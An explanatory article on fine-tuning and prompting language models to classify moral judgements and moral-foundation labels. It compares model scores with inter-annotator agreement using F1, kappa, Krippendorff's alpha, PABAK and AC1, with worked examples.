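# How well fine-tuned language models classify moral judgements, compared with agreement between human annotators

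## What is being classified and how a model is fine-tuned to do it

Moral classification is a natural language processing (NLP) task in which a program reads a text and assigns it a moral label, such as "wrong" for a description of an action or "loyalty" for a political tweet. To build such a program, researchers first have people, called annotators, label thousands of texts by hand. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained language model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text, by training it further on the labelled examples.

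Annotators often disagree about moral labels, so many studies report inter-annotator agreement alongside the model's score. Agreement measures how often, or how far beyond chance, annotators give the same text the same label. Comparing the two numbers to see whether a model matches human agreement is difficult because they come from different formulas, and because "moral classification" covers at least two tasks that have little in common.

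### Verdicts and values

A verdict task asks whether people judge an action wrong, or whom they judge to be in the wrong. A moral-foundation task asks which moral values a text expresses, whatever the reader thinks of them. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) sorted 92 NLP papers on morality by goal and put the two tasks in separate categories. The largest group, with 24 papers, was on predicting values. Four papers dealt with ethical judgement, and nine more presented "ethical advisors" that judge actions on request. Of the 92 papers, 61 did not define the moral terms they used.

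An annotator on a moral-foundation task would probably label the invented tweet "Anyone who burns the flag spits on the men who died for it" as loyalty, and perhaps sanctity. These labels don't record whether flag-burning is wrong, so an annotator who sees nothing wrong with it can give the same ones. Other tasks do label whether an act is wrong. *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used the sentence "I kicked my dog" to probe a model trained on ETHICS, its dataset of moral scenarios. The sentence contains no moral vocabulary, so to label it "wrong", a model needs some association between kicking, dogs and what people condemn.

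A good score on one task is weak evidence that a model will do well on the other. A model could do well on the tweets by picking up words like "traitor" and "sacred" and still misjudge the dog-kicking example. The reverse is also possible, because being able to predict that people condemn dog-kicking doesn't help a model recognise an appeal to tradition.

### What a correct prediction matches

Philosophers separate descriptive ethics, which studies what people judge right or wrong, from normative (or prescriptive) ethics, which argues about what is right or wrong. The datasets are descriptive, and Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) explicitly describe theirs this way in *SCRUPLES*. They collected personal stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and counted the votes other users cast in the comments.

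ETHICS is less clear-cut. Hendrycks and colleagues describe its commonsense part as a test of knowledge about what should be, but the labels for its short scenarios record the judgements of crowd workers (people paid to do small online jobs) in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When ten workers from India relabelled each short test scenario, their majority matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings and had little to do with culture.

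A correct prediction therefore matches the judgement of the annotators, who may be mistaken. If the same kind of data came from a society that approved of duelling, the top-scoring model would call duels acceptable. Vida and colleagues object that several projects start from descriptive data but then make normative judgements, because their models judge situations that no annotator saw. Their best-known example is Delphi, which returns a moral judgement on an action, although its builders had described their aim as descriptive. The objection seems right about how people use such models, but it does not undermine the scores as long as a score is read as how often the model matches particular annotators.

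### Moral foundations theory

Most work on detecting values is based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed to explain where moral judgements come from and why they vary. The theory proposes five innate foundations, each pairing a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity (or purity) and degradation. Some later versions add liberty and oppression. The theory holds that people everywhere have all the foundations but weigh them differently. Care and fairness matter to people across the political spectrum, while loyalty, authority and sanctity matter more to conservatives. Of the 92 papers in the survey by Vida and colleagues, 49 used this theory. Vida and colleagues point out that it is a psychological theory that gives no principle for telling right from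 wrong, and that at least one NLP paper had mistaken it for an ethical framework.

Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, had annotators mark the virtue and vice of each moral foundation separately, because a tweet about someone getting hurt may not express any concern for care. With a "nonmoral" option, this gave 11 possible labels, and a tweet could carry several moral ones. The annotators were undergraduates who went through repeated training. They were told to aim for consistency, but to avoid shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own reading. Ten of the 13 placed themselves on the liberal side. Their labels are also descriptive, because they record how these students read the tweets.

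### One post, four annotators

Suppose four annotators read this invented post: "They sent our boys to war and left them to sleep on the street." The first marks care and loyalty. The second marks only care. The third marks care, fairness and loyalty, and the fourth calls the post nonmoral. (To keep things short, the example merges each virtue with its vice.)

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
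|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 4 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Majority label (at least half) | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority label (more than half) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Inclusive label | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Soft label | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

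Researchers score a model by checking its predictions against a reference label, which they can derive from these four rows in several ways. One is to use the majority label, the one that most annotators chose. Hoover and colleagues count a value as present if at least 50% of annotators marked it, so two out of four is enough and the post is labelled as expressing loyalty. A stricter rule that required more than half would drop that label. Such ties are common in their tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, where 61% of the majority labels that came from an even number of annotators were chosen by exactly half the annotators.

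The inclusive label counts a value as present if at least one annotator marked it. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) describes this as the usual practice among researchers who fine-tune models on moral values. It lists MoralBERT, a set of fine-tuned models, as an example, but the *MoralBERT* paper (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50% threshold for its Twitter and Reddit labels. The choice of rule can change how models compare with people, so it is worth checking which one a study actually used.

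The soft label records the share of annotators who chose each label. For the post above, the shares add up to more than one because annotators answered a separate yes-or-no question about each value. In Scruples, each vote goes to one of five options (the author is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or there is too little information), so the shares add up to one. In one story, the author shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak. All seven voters blamed the salesperson, so the soft label gives "other" a share of one.

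### Fine-tuning, step by step

Many of the studies start from BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in 2018, or from one of its variants. The smaller version of BERT has about 110 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

First, a tokeniser splits the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, and puts a special marker in front. The number of tokens is limited. Preniqi and colleagues allowed 150, which suits tweets. The limit for the commonsense part of ETHICS was 512, and some of its longer stories exceed what such models can usually process.

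Next, BERT's encoder processes all the tokens together and returns a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) uses a common method that keeps only the vector for the opening marker, which has 768 numbers and represents the whole text.

A new classification layer then maps this vector *h* to one score per class, using a weight matrix *W* and an offset *b*: scores = *Wh* + *b*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if the layer is classifying whether a post expresses loyalty and gives 1.2 for "present" and 0.4 for "absent", the probability of "present" is e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4), or about 0.69.

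Training measures how bad that answer is with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reference label. The loss is 0.37 if the reference label is "present" and 1.17 if it is "absent". The two majority rules give different labels to the post about the soldiers, so the same output leads to a small correction under one rule and a large one in the opposite direction under the other. With the soft label, the loss is the average of the two losses, 0.77, and it would be lowest if the model answered 0.5.

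An optimiser then adjusts all the weights slightly, in both BERT and the new layer, to lower the loss. Preniqi and colleagues did this in batches of 16 texts and went through the training data five times. They trained a separate model for each virtue and vice. Because most texts express none of them, they weighted each class by the total number of training texts divided by the number in that class. Only 715 of their roughly 36,000 texts carried the purity label, so an error on one of these added about fifty times as much to the loss as an error on a text without it. Without this weighting, a model could reach a low loss by never predicting purity.

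The last step is to test the model on texts it has not seen. Preniqi and colleagues held back 20% of the data for this. Ren and colleagues split theirs into five parts and tested on each in turn. They kept all annotations of a tweet in the same part, so that no model was trained on a test tweet with another annotator's label. The Reddit stories need an extra precaution, because users sometimes edit a post after reading the comments and reveal the verdict. Lourie and colleagues recovered the original wording from copies that a bot had saved, and Hendrycks and colleagues left edited posts out of their test sets.

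Hendrycks and colleagues departed from this recipe by using the normal ETHICS test set to choose settings such as the learning rate, as well as to measure performance. They also reported the best result across runs. This probably makes those scores somewhat too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Prompted models

A prompted model is a general-purpose language model that gets instructions in plain language and no further training on the task, so its weights don't change. Skorski and Landowska tested three such models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Their prompt told the model that it was an expert in moral psychology and asked it to mark each of the five foundations "true" if the text expressed it and "false" if not. The prompt named the foundations but didn't define them or include labelled examples.

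Other researchers put a few examples into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, 32 labelled examples for the short commonsense scenarios. For the long scenarios, the prompt had room for only eight examples, all of them short. The models they fine-tuned on the same task learned from 13,910 examples.

This difference matters for any comparison with annotators, because fine-tuning shows a model thousands of decisions by the same people whose labels are later used to grade it, including how readily they tick a box. A prompted model has to use its own threshold for when a text "expresses" loyalty, and it can lose points if that threshold differs from the annotators', even when its reading of the text is reasonable.

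### The datasets

Six datasets supply most of the results on both tasks, and they treat disagreement differently. ETHICS excludes contested cases. It keeps a short commonsense scenario only if at least four of the five workers who relabelled it agreed, and a long story only if it received at least 100 votes with 95% on one side. Scruples keeps the divisive cases and their vote counts, but the number of votes per story is uneven, with a mean of about 19 and a median of eight. Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi, combines several earlier datasets, including Scruples and part of ETHICS, so its labels were collected in different ways.

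The news annotations come from *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* (Hopp, Fisher and colleagues, 2021). To capture quick, intuitive reactions, the researchers assigned each crowd worker one foundation per article and asked them to highlight passages that reflected it. A worker assigned care did not look for loyalty, so a missing highlight does not always mean that a worker judged the foundation absent. Skorski and Landowska used 73,001 of these annotations on 54,867 passages. At least two thirds of the passages therefore have only one annotation, which makes their majority, inclusive and soft labels identical.

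Published counts for the same corpus don't always match. Hoover and colleagues report 13 annotators for the Twitter corpus, while Ren and colleagues, and Skorski and Landowska, report 23. The Reddit corpus size given below is the one Skorski and Landowska used.

| Dataset | Texts | Size | Annotators | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, commonsense part | First-person scenarios, from one sentence to six paragraphs | About 22,000 (of over 130,000 in ETHICS) | Crowd workers (short); Reddit voters (long) | 5 (short); at least 100 votes (long) |
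| Norm Bank | Mostly short descriptions of actions | About 1.7 million | Those of the source datasets | Varies by source |
| Scruples, anecdotes | Personal stories | 32,766 | Reddit commenters | Median of 8 |
| Scruples, dilemmas | Pairs of short actions; which is less ethical? | 10,000 pairs | Crowd workers | 5 in training data, 10 in test data |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | Tweets on seven topics | 35,108 | Trained undergraduates | 3 to 8, mostly 3 or 4 |
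| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | Reddit comments | 17,885 | 6 trained annotators | At least 3 |
| eMFD news annotations | Passages from news articles | 54,867 passages | Crowd workers | About 1.3 on average |

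## How classifier scores and annotator agreement are calculated

Suppose two annotators, Maya and Tom, read the same 1,000 texts. Each flags 100 as moral, and they have 60 of those texts in common.

| | Tom: moral | Tom: not moral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya: moral | 60 (*a*) | 40 (*b*) | 100 |
| Maya: not moral | 40 (*c*) | 860 (*d*) | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A table like this can be used to calculate the agreement between two people, such as Maya and Tom, or a model's score if the model replaces Tom and Maya's labels are the reference. Common statistics calculated from these four counts range from 0.56 to 0.92.

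### Scores for a classifier

If we treat Tom's labels as a model's predictions and Maya's as the reference, accuracy is the share of texts on which the two sets of labels match, (*a* + *d*) / *n*, or 0.92. A program that never flagged any text would still have an accuracy of 0.90.

Precision is the share of the model's flags that the reference confirms, *a* / (*a* + *c*). Recall is the share of the reference's moral texts that the model finds, *a* / (*a* + *b*). Both are 0.60 here. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

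F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 0.60

A model that flagged all 1,000 texts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, for an F1 of 0.18. The formula does not include *d*, so the texts that nobody flagged do not affect F1. F1 is also the same if Tom is the reference and Maya is the model.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. For "not moral", F1 is 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*), or 0.96, so the macro F1 is 0.78. Papers on moral foundations often average only the F1 scores for the presence of each foundation, leaving out the easy "absent" class. This average is also called macro F1, but it is much lower.

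Balanced accuracy averages the recall of the two classes. Here it is (0.60 + 0.96) / 2, again 0.78. A program that gives every text the same label gets 0.50.

Calculating the area under the ROC curve (AUC) requires a model that gives each text a score, such as a probability. The researcher lowers the threshold for flagging step by step and plots recall against the false positive rate, *c* / (*c* + *d*). The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen moral text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen nonmoral one. Guessing gives 0.5. There is usually no human AUC to compare with a model's, because an annotator who only answers yes or no supplies a single point on the plot. If straight lines join that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners, the area under them equals balanced accuracy.

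AUC can also be high when most of a classifier's alarms are false. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, simulated a detector of seizures in newborns' brain recordings that correctly classified 90% of seizure moments and 90% of non-seizure moments. Its AUC was 0.9 both when the two classes were equally common and when non-seizure moments outnumbered seizure moments 50 to 1. In the second case, false alarms outnumbered correct ones by more than five to one, and F1 would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.26.

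All these scores need one reference label per text. Cross-entropy, the same loss that fine-tuning lowers, can use the soft label instead. For each text it is

−Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the soft label's share for label *k* and *q*ₖ is the model's probability for it. Researchers average this over the texts. Three of the four annotators marked care in the earlier post about the soldiers. A model that answers 0.75 for care gets 0.56, and one that answers 0.95 gets 0.79, though both are right under the majority label. No answer can get below 0.56 on that label, because the annotators disagree. The best possible cross-entropy therefore differs between datasets, and a raw value means little without it.

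### Agreement and what counts as chance

Raw agreement between two annotators has the same formula as accuracy, so Maya and Tom's raw agreement is 0.92. With more than two annotators, researchers calculate the share of pairs that agree. Four annotators make six pairs. For the soldiers post, three of the six pairs agree on the care label, so agreement on that label is 0.50 for that text.

Some of this agreement is luck. If Maya and Tom had each flagged 100 texts at random, they would both have flagged about 1% of the texts and both left about 81% unflagged, so they would have agreed on 82%. Chance-corrected coefficients ask how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators filled:

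(*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the raw agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, shows that the main coefficients differ in how they estimate *P*ₑ.

| Statistic | What it assumes about chance | Labels it needs | Maya and Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| PABAK | Both classes are equally likely | Pairs of labels on the same texts | 0.84 |
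| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator guesses at their own rate | Two annotators who both label every text | 0.56 |
| Fleiss' kappa | All annotators guess at one shared rate | The same number of labels for every text | 0.56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | One shared rate, corrected for small samples | Any number; texts may have gaps | 0.56 |

PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) fixes *P*ₑ at one half, which reduces the kappa formula to 2*P*ₒ − 1. It is therefore raw agreement on a different scale. It assumes that an annotator who guessed would flag half the texts, although Maya and Tom flag only one in ten.

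Cohen's kappa uses the rates at which the two people actually flagged, so *P*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56. Fleiss' kappa estimates a single rate from everyone's pooled labels. Artstein and Poesio point out that, despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For labels with no order, such as "moral" and "not moral", it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. When two annotators label everything, alpha is not exactly equal to Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures in NLP, equates them. Artstein and Poesio give an example with 100 utterances in which one person uses a label 30 times and the other 40 times. Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and Scott's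 pi 0.341, and alpha works out at 0.344.

The gap between Cohen's kappa and the pooled coefficients is tiny there, but it grows when one rater flags much more often than the other. Cohen's kappa attributes part of that difference to chance, while the pooled coefficients count it as disagreement. This could matter when a prompted model with a looser threshold replaces an annotator.

Missing labels are a practical reason to prefer alpha. The number of annotators per tweet varies in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, but Fleiss' kappa in its original form requires the same number for every text. Alpha can use every tweet with at least two labels. No coefficient can measure agreement on a text with only one label, and most of the news passages in the eMFD data have only one. Researchers also have to record missing judgements as missing, because entering "no" for every foundation that an eMFD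 worker wasn't looking for would create false agreement.

These coefficients also normally assume one category per text, which is a problem for posts with several labels. The usual solution is to calculate a separate coefficient for each moral value. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends Fleiss' kappa to items with more than one label, but still recommends checking each category, because the overall coefficient can obscure low agreement in one of them.

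### Rare labels

Most texts don't express a given moral value, so the "absent" class is usually far larger than the "present" class. The table below shows how this imbalance affects the statistics. The middle column compares Maya with a program that never flags anything, and the last column adds 9,000 texts that neither Maya nor Tom flags.

| | Maya and Tom, 1,000 texts | Maya and a program that never flags | Maya and Tom, 10,000 texts |
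|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement or accuracy | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Macro F1, both classes | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F1 on "moral" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0 | 0.60 |

A useless program scores nearly as high as Tom on raw agreement or PABAK. Adding the 9,000 easy texts brings both statistics close to 1, even though Maya and Tom agree no better on which texts are moral.

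Accuracy can also be much higher than F1 in real data. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to label 16,123 comments from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. They asked about one foundation at a time and gave its definition. Accuracy ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across the six foundations, but F1 was much lower. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.53 on care, 0.19 on purity and 0.17 on proportionality. Rathje and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to comments that the models correctly left unflagged.

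They also asked whether a comment had any moral content, which is a much more common label. Accuracy fell to between 0.63 and 0.68, but F1 rose to 0.65 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4 Turbo, making this the models' worst category by accuracy and their best by F1. A BERT model fine-tuned on the same corpus did better than either GPT model, but one fine-tuned on tweets did worse than GPT on several foundations. The runs date from January and February 2024, so they are weak evidence about current prompted models.

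Annotators' agreement can look just as flattering. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, had 542 people in the United States carry a device that recorded short snippets of their day. At least three trained undergraduates labelled each of the 50,961 transcripts, and only 4.7% had moral content. The agreement figures are PABAKs:

| Label | PABAK |
|---|---|
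| Moral (any kind) | 0.80 |
| Degradation | 0.94 |
| Care | 0.95 |
| Harm, authority | 0.97 |
| Fairness, cheating, purity | 0.98 |
| Loyalty, betrayal | 0.99 |
| Subversion | 1.00 |

PABAK can be close to 1 for a rare label even when annotators never agree on where it applies, so subversion's high score doesn't show that people recognise it almost perfectly. If two annotators each flagged one snippet in a thousand and never the same one, their PABAK would be 0.996, which rounds to 1.00, but their F1 would be zero. Atari and colleagues take the table to mean that care and cheating are the easiest labels to detect, but care, which dominated the moral talk they found, has the second-lowest PABAK of the ten specific labels. The PABAK ranking probably depends more on how rare the labels are than on how easy they are to recognise.

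The 0.80 for "moral" is also hard to interpret. It means that pairs of annotators agreed about 90% of the time. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, constructed several tables of 100 items with exactly that raw agreement:

| Both say yes | They disagree | Both say no | PABAK | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
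| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the raters never agree on a case of the rarer class. PABAK alone doesn't show which of these tables the everyday-talk annotators resemble.

Atari and colleagues warn about imbalance when they report a PABAK of 0.59 for "moral" in a set of Facebook posts. But they also apply the usual rule of thumb that an agreement coefficient over 0.6 is adequate. By that rule, Maya and Tom's agreement is adequate when measured with PABAK but not with kappa. James notes that researchers disagree on such cut-offs and that scores from different agreement measures are not always comparable.

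### Is a low kappa misleading?

Many researchers consider it a defect that kappa falls when one label is much more common than the others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa for this reason. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) had two annotators check the output of an automated pipeline, most of which was correct. Kappa fell to zero in subsets where one annotator always chose the dominant label, while raw agreement stayed high. When one annotator gives the same answer every time, raw agreement equals chance agreement, which makes kappa zero.

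Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. In their view, reliability is the ability to tell categories apart, and annotators can often agree without that ability when one category is very common. A value of zero therefore means that the sample gives no evidence that the annotators can tell the categories apart. It doesn't prove that they were careless, since the sample may have contained very few items from the rarer categories.

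James's guide rates raw agreement and both kappas as highly sensitive to label imbalance, alpha as moderately sensitive, and Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient, as having low sensitivity. It advises researchers to take label frequencies into account when they report agreement. On yes-or-no labels, however, alpha can hardly be less sensitive than Fleiss' kappa, because the two are nearly identical.

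AC1 stays high for a questionable reason. It estimates chance agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of texts flagged, so the estimate shrinks as a label gets rarer. Maya and Tom get an AC1 of 0.90, but Maya and the program that never flags a text get 0.89.

Kljajic and colleagues tested whether this matters by simulating groups of accurate and inaccurate raters and checking whether each agreement measure could be used to tell them apart. With balanced classes, Fleiss' kappa and AC1 both scored about 0.99 on a weighted accuracy scale where passing every rater scores 0.66. With one class 25 times as common as the other, kappa still scored at least 0.96, but AC1 fell to 0.85 in one set of simulations and 0.80 in another. The simulated data were seizure annotations, so the exact figures won't carry over to moral labels, but AC1's weakness comes from its formula. In a study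 of moral values, the rare label is usually the one of interest, so F1 or kappa for that label seems more informative than a measure that barely changes when nobody finds it.

### When F1 and kappa converge

Maya and Tom's F1 and kappa are close, and with 10,000 texts they are almost equal. This is a general result. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, showed that kappa approaches the average F1 between pairs of experts as the number of negative cases grows. In terms of the four counts, Cohen's kappa is

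2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)]

When *d* is very large, only the terms that contain it matter. The numerator becomes 2*ad* and the denominator *d*(2*a* + *b* + *c*). The *d* cancels, which leaves the formula for F1.

*F-measure* (Evans, 2025) illustrates this with a table in which *a* is 227, *b* is 31 and *c* is 50. F1 is 0.849 whatever *d* is, but kappa rises from 0.675 when *d* is 192 to 0.848 when *d* is about 40,000.

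For a rare moral value, the kappa between two annotators is roughly equal to their F1. This approximation fails for common labels. If Maya and Tom each judged 500 of 1,000 actions wrong and agreed on 400 of those, their F1 would be 0.80 and their kappa 0.60. Comparing a model's F1 of 0.70 with that kappa would make the model look better than people, even though Tom's F1 against Maya's labels is higher than the model's. The approximation also fails for macro F1 if the average includes the common class. In the 10,000-text example, macro F1 is 0.80 and kappa is 0.60.

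### Comparing a model with people

A sound comparison uses the same statistic for the model and for people, on the same texts. If Maya's labels are the reference, the model's F1 should be compared with Tom's F1 of 0.60. Using the same texts matters because agreement varies widely between tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-annotation studies with prompted models. People's average reliability was 0.61 on the seven tasks where they agreed most and 0.28 on the other seven. A model that scored 0.44 would be well below the human average on the high-agreement tasks and well above it on the rest.

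Model and annotator scores also need comparable references. A majority label averages out some individual quirks, so a model scored against it has a steadier reference than an annotator scored against another annotator. Kljajic and colleagues recommend replacing each annotator in turn with the model and measuring how much Fleiss' kappa changes. When they tried this on a published seizure detector, it failed because agreement fell by more than their allowed margin. The detector passed a looser test, which compared its agreement with the experts' majority label to the experts' agreement with one another.

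Both numbers also need confidence intervals, which James calls essential. One common method, the bootstrap, draws a sample of texts from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Maya and Tom, standard approximations give intervals of roughly 0.52 to 0.68 for F1 and 0.47 to 0.64 for kappa. These are wide even with 1,000 texts because Maya and Tom flagged only 140 of them between them. To compare a model with Tom, it is better to calculate both F1 scores in every round and find the interval for their difference, since a difficult text can lower both scores.

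This is especially important when human samples are small. *HUME* (2025) compared people with models on tasks that had only 20 to 50 items. On emotion classification, people scored 45.8, with an interval from 32.6 to 59.7, and the best model scored 75.4. The difference is too large to be explained by the small sample. But the annotators' kappa was only 0.39, and *HUME* suggests that the model may have learned quirks of the labels instead of understanding emotions better.

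Even when a model and people are compared on the same task, the result can depend on the statistic. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people and the prompted model Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted details of how research papers had used human annotators. People agreed with each other on 79.2% of answers, and the model agreed with individual people on 74.8%. But Krippendorff's alpha, averaged across the categories, was slightly higher for the model (0.602) than for people (0.585).

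## Whether agreement between annotators limits a model's score

Many researchers treat agreement between annotators as an upper limit on a model's score. They reason that a model can't agree with people more often than people agree with each other, so if annotators agree on 80% of texts, the best score a model could get is 80%.

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) hypothesised that agreement between annotators "approximates an upper bound" on a classifier's performance. They used over 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, which 83 people had labelled as negative, neutral or positive, and some data from earlier projects, such as tweets about Dow Jones stocks. They trained support vector machines, a type of classifier older than BERT, on these labels. For both annotators and classifiers, they calculated a version of Krippendorff's alpha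 that penalises confusing positive with negative more than confusing either with neutral.

| Tweets | Alpha between annotators | Alpha of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.528 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.443 |
| Dow Jones stocks | 0.438 | 0.475 |
| German | 0.344 | 0.425 |
| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 0.329 | 0.465 |

The Polish classifier's results fit the hypothesis well. Its score peaked at 0.536 with 150,000 training tweets, and Mozetič and colleagues concluded that labelling more tweets is not worthwhile once a classifier stops improving.

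The last three rows don't fit the idea that agreement limits a model's score. Mozetič and colleagues mostly blame problems with the annotation, and they advise against using agreement as a guide when alpha is below 0.4. Their explanation is convincing for the Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian tweets, because the agreement figure comes from 1,880 Serbian tweets, while each of the other two languages had a single, fairly consistent annotator. The German gap is harder to dismiss. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, and poor labels should also have lowered the classifier's score, since it was trained and tested on them.

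### An action that 70% of people condemn

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, even when the annotators make no mistakes. Suppose 70% of people would answer "yes" when asked whether some action is wrong, and annotators are drawn at random from this population. Two annotators both say yes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both say no with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A model that always says yes agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time.

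The model beats a human annotator by always giving the more popular answer, which takes no special moral insight. A randomly chosen person gives the minority answer three times in ten.

The gap grows if the reference is a majority label, because a majority vote also gives the minority answer less often than one annotator does. If each annotator has a 70% chance of answering "yes", the majority answer is "yes" with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%, for three annotators and 84% for five.

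| Reference | Model that always says yes | One more person |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 70% | 58% |
| Majority of three | 78% | 61% |
| Majority of five | 84% | 63% |

The figures in the last column are lower because the extra person says no 30% of the time. With a panel of five, the extra person matches the majority with probability 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 63%. As the panel grows, the model's agreement with the majority would approach 100%, and the extra person's would approach 70%. A paper that compared the model's 84% with the 58% agreement between pairs of annotators would report a gap of 26 points, of which 14 come from scoring the model against the majority instead of a single annotator.

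Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend that when a task has no objective answer, the model should be scored against one annotator at a time and the results averaged, instead of using majority labels. They also propose a more intuitive unit, "rater equivalence", the size of the smallest panel of people whose combined judgement scores higher than the model. In the example, the majority vote of three people matches another randomly chosen person 61% of the time, and the majority vote of five does so 63% of the time. No majority-vote panel of any size would beat the model's 70%.

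The result doesn't depend on the number 70. If a share *p* of people say yes, then

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² ≤ max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

If a share *p* of annotators give a text one of two labels and the rest give it the other, two randomly drawn annotators agree with probability *p* × *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). The more popular label matches one randomly drawn annotator with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. The first probability can't exceed the second, because it is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, and a weighted average can't exceed the larger of the numbers it averages. The same proof works for more than two labels. Because the inequality holds for each text, it also holds for the average over a dataset. Agreement between randomly drawn annotators is therefore at or below the best score a model could get against one of them.

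When most people say yes, the gap between the two sides is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the share who say yes. The gap is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when three quarters of people say yes. It is zero when everyone agrees and when people split evenly.

Agreement between annotators would limit a model's score if every text were either unanimous or a toss-up. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, make almost the same assumption, that annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. If 800 of 1,000 items are easy and the coins are fair, two annotators agree on about 900 items, and on average no model would match one annotator on more than that. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call their assumption a simplification and suggest that items may have more than one degree of hardness. That seems likely for moral questions. An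 action that 70% of people condemn is neither easy nor a coin flip, and on such items a model can match one annotator more often than two annotators match each other.

### Models that beat agreement

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that a system can't score higher than the agreement between annotators. They found several papers that stated it, some by prominent researchers, but none that cited a source. A professional literature search service couldn't find a source either. The search did find six papers, four of them biomedical, with 20 systems that scored above agreement. The median agreement for these systems was 0.75 and their median score was 0.84.

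Twenty counterexamples are enough to refute a strict limit, but some are weaker than they look. The papers typically compare a system's F1 with the annotators' agreement, often measured by kappa, which can be well below F1 when labels are common. One of the six papers was about detecting lies in recordings of real trials, where people did only slightly better than chance. A program can detect lies more accurately than people do without agreeing with them more than they agree with each other.

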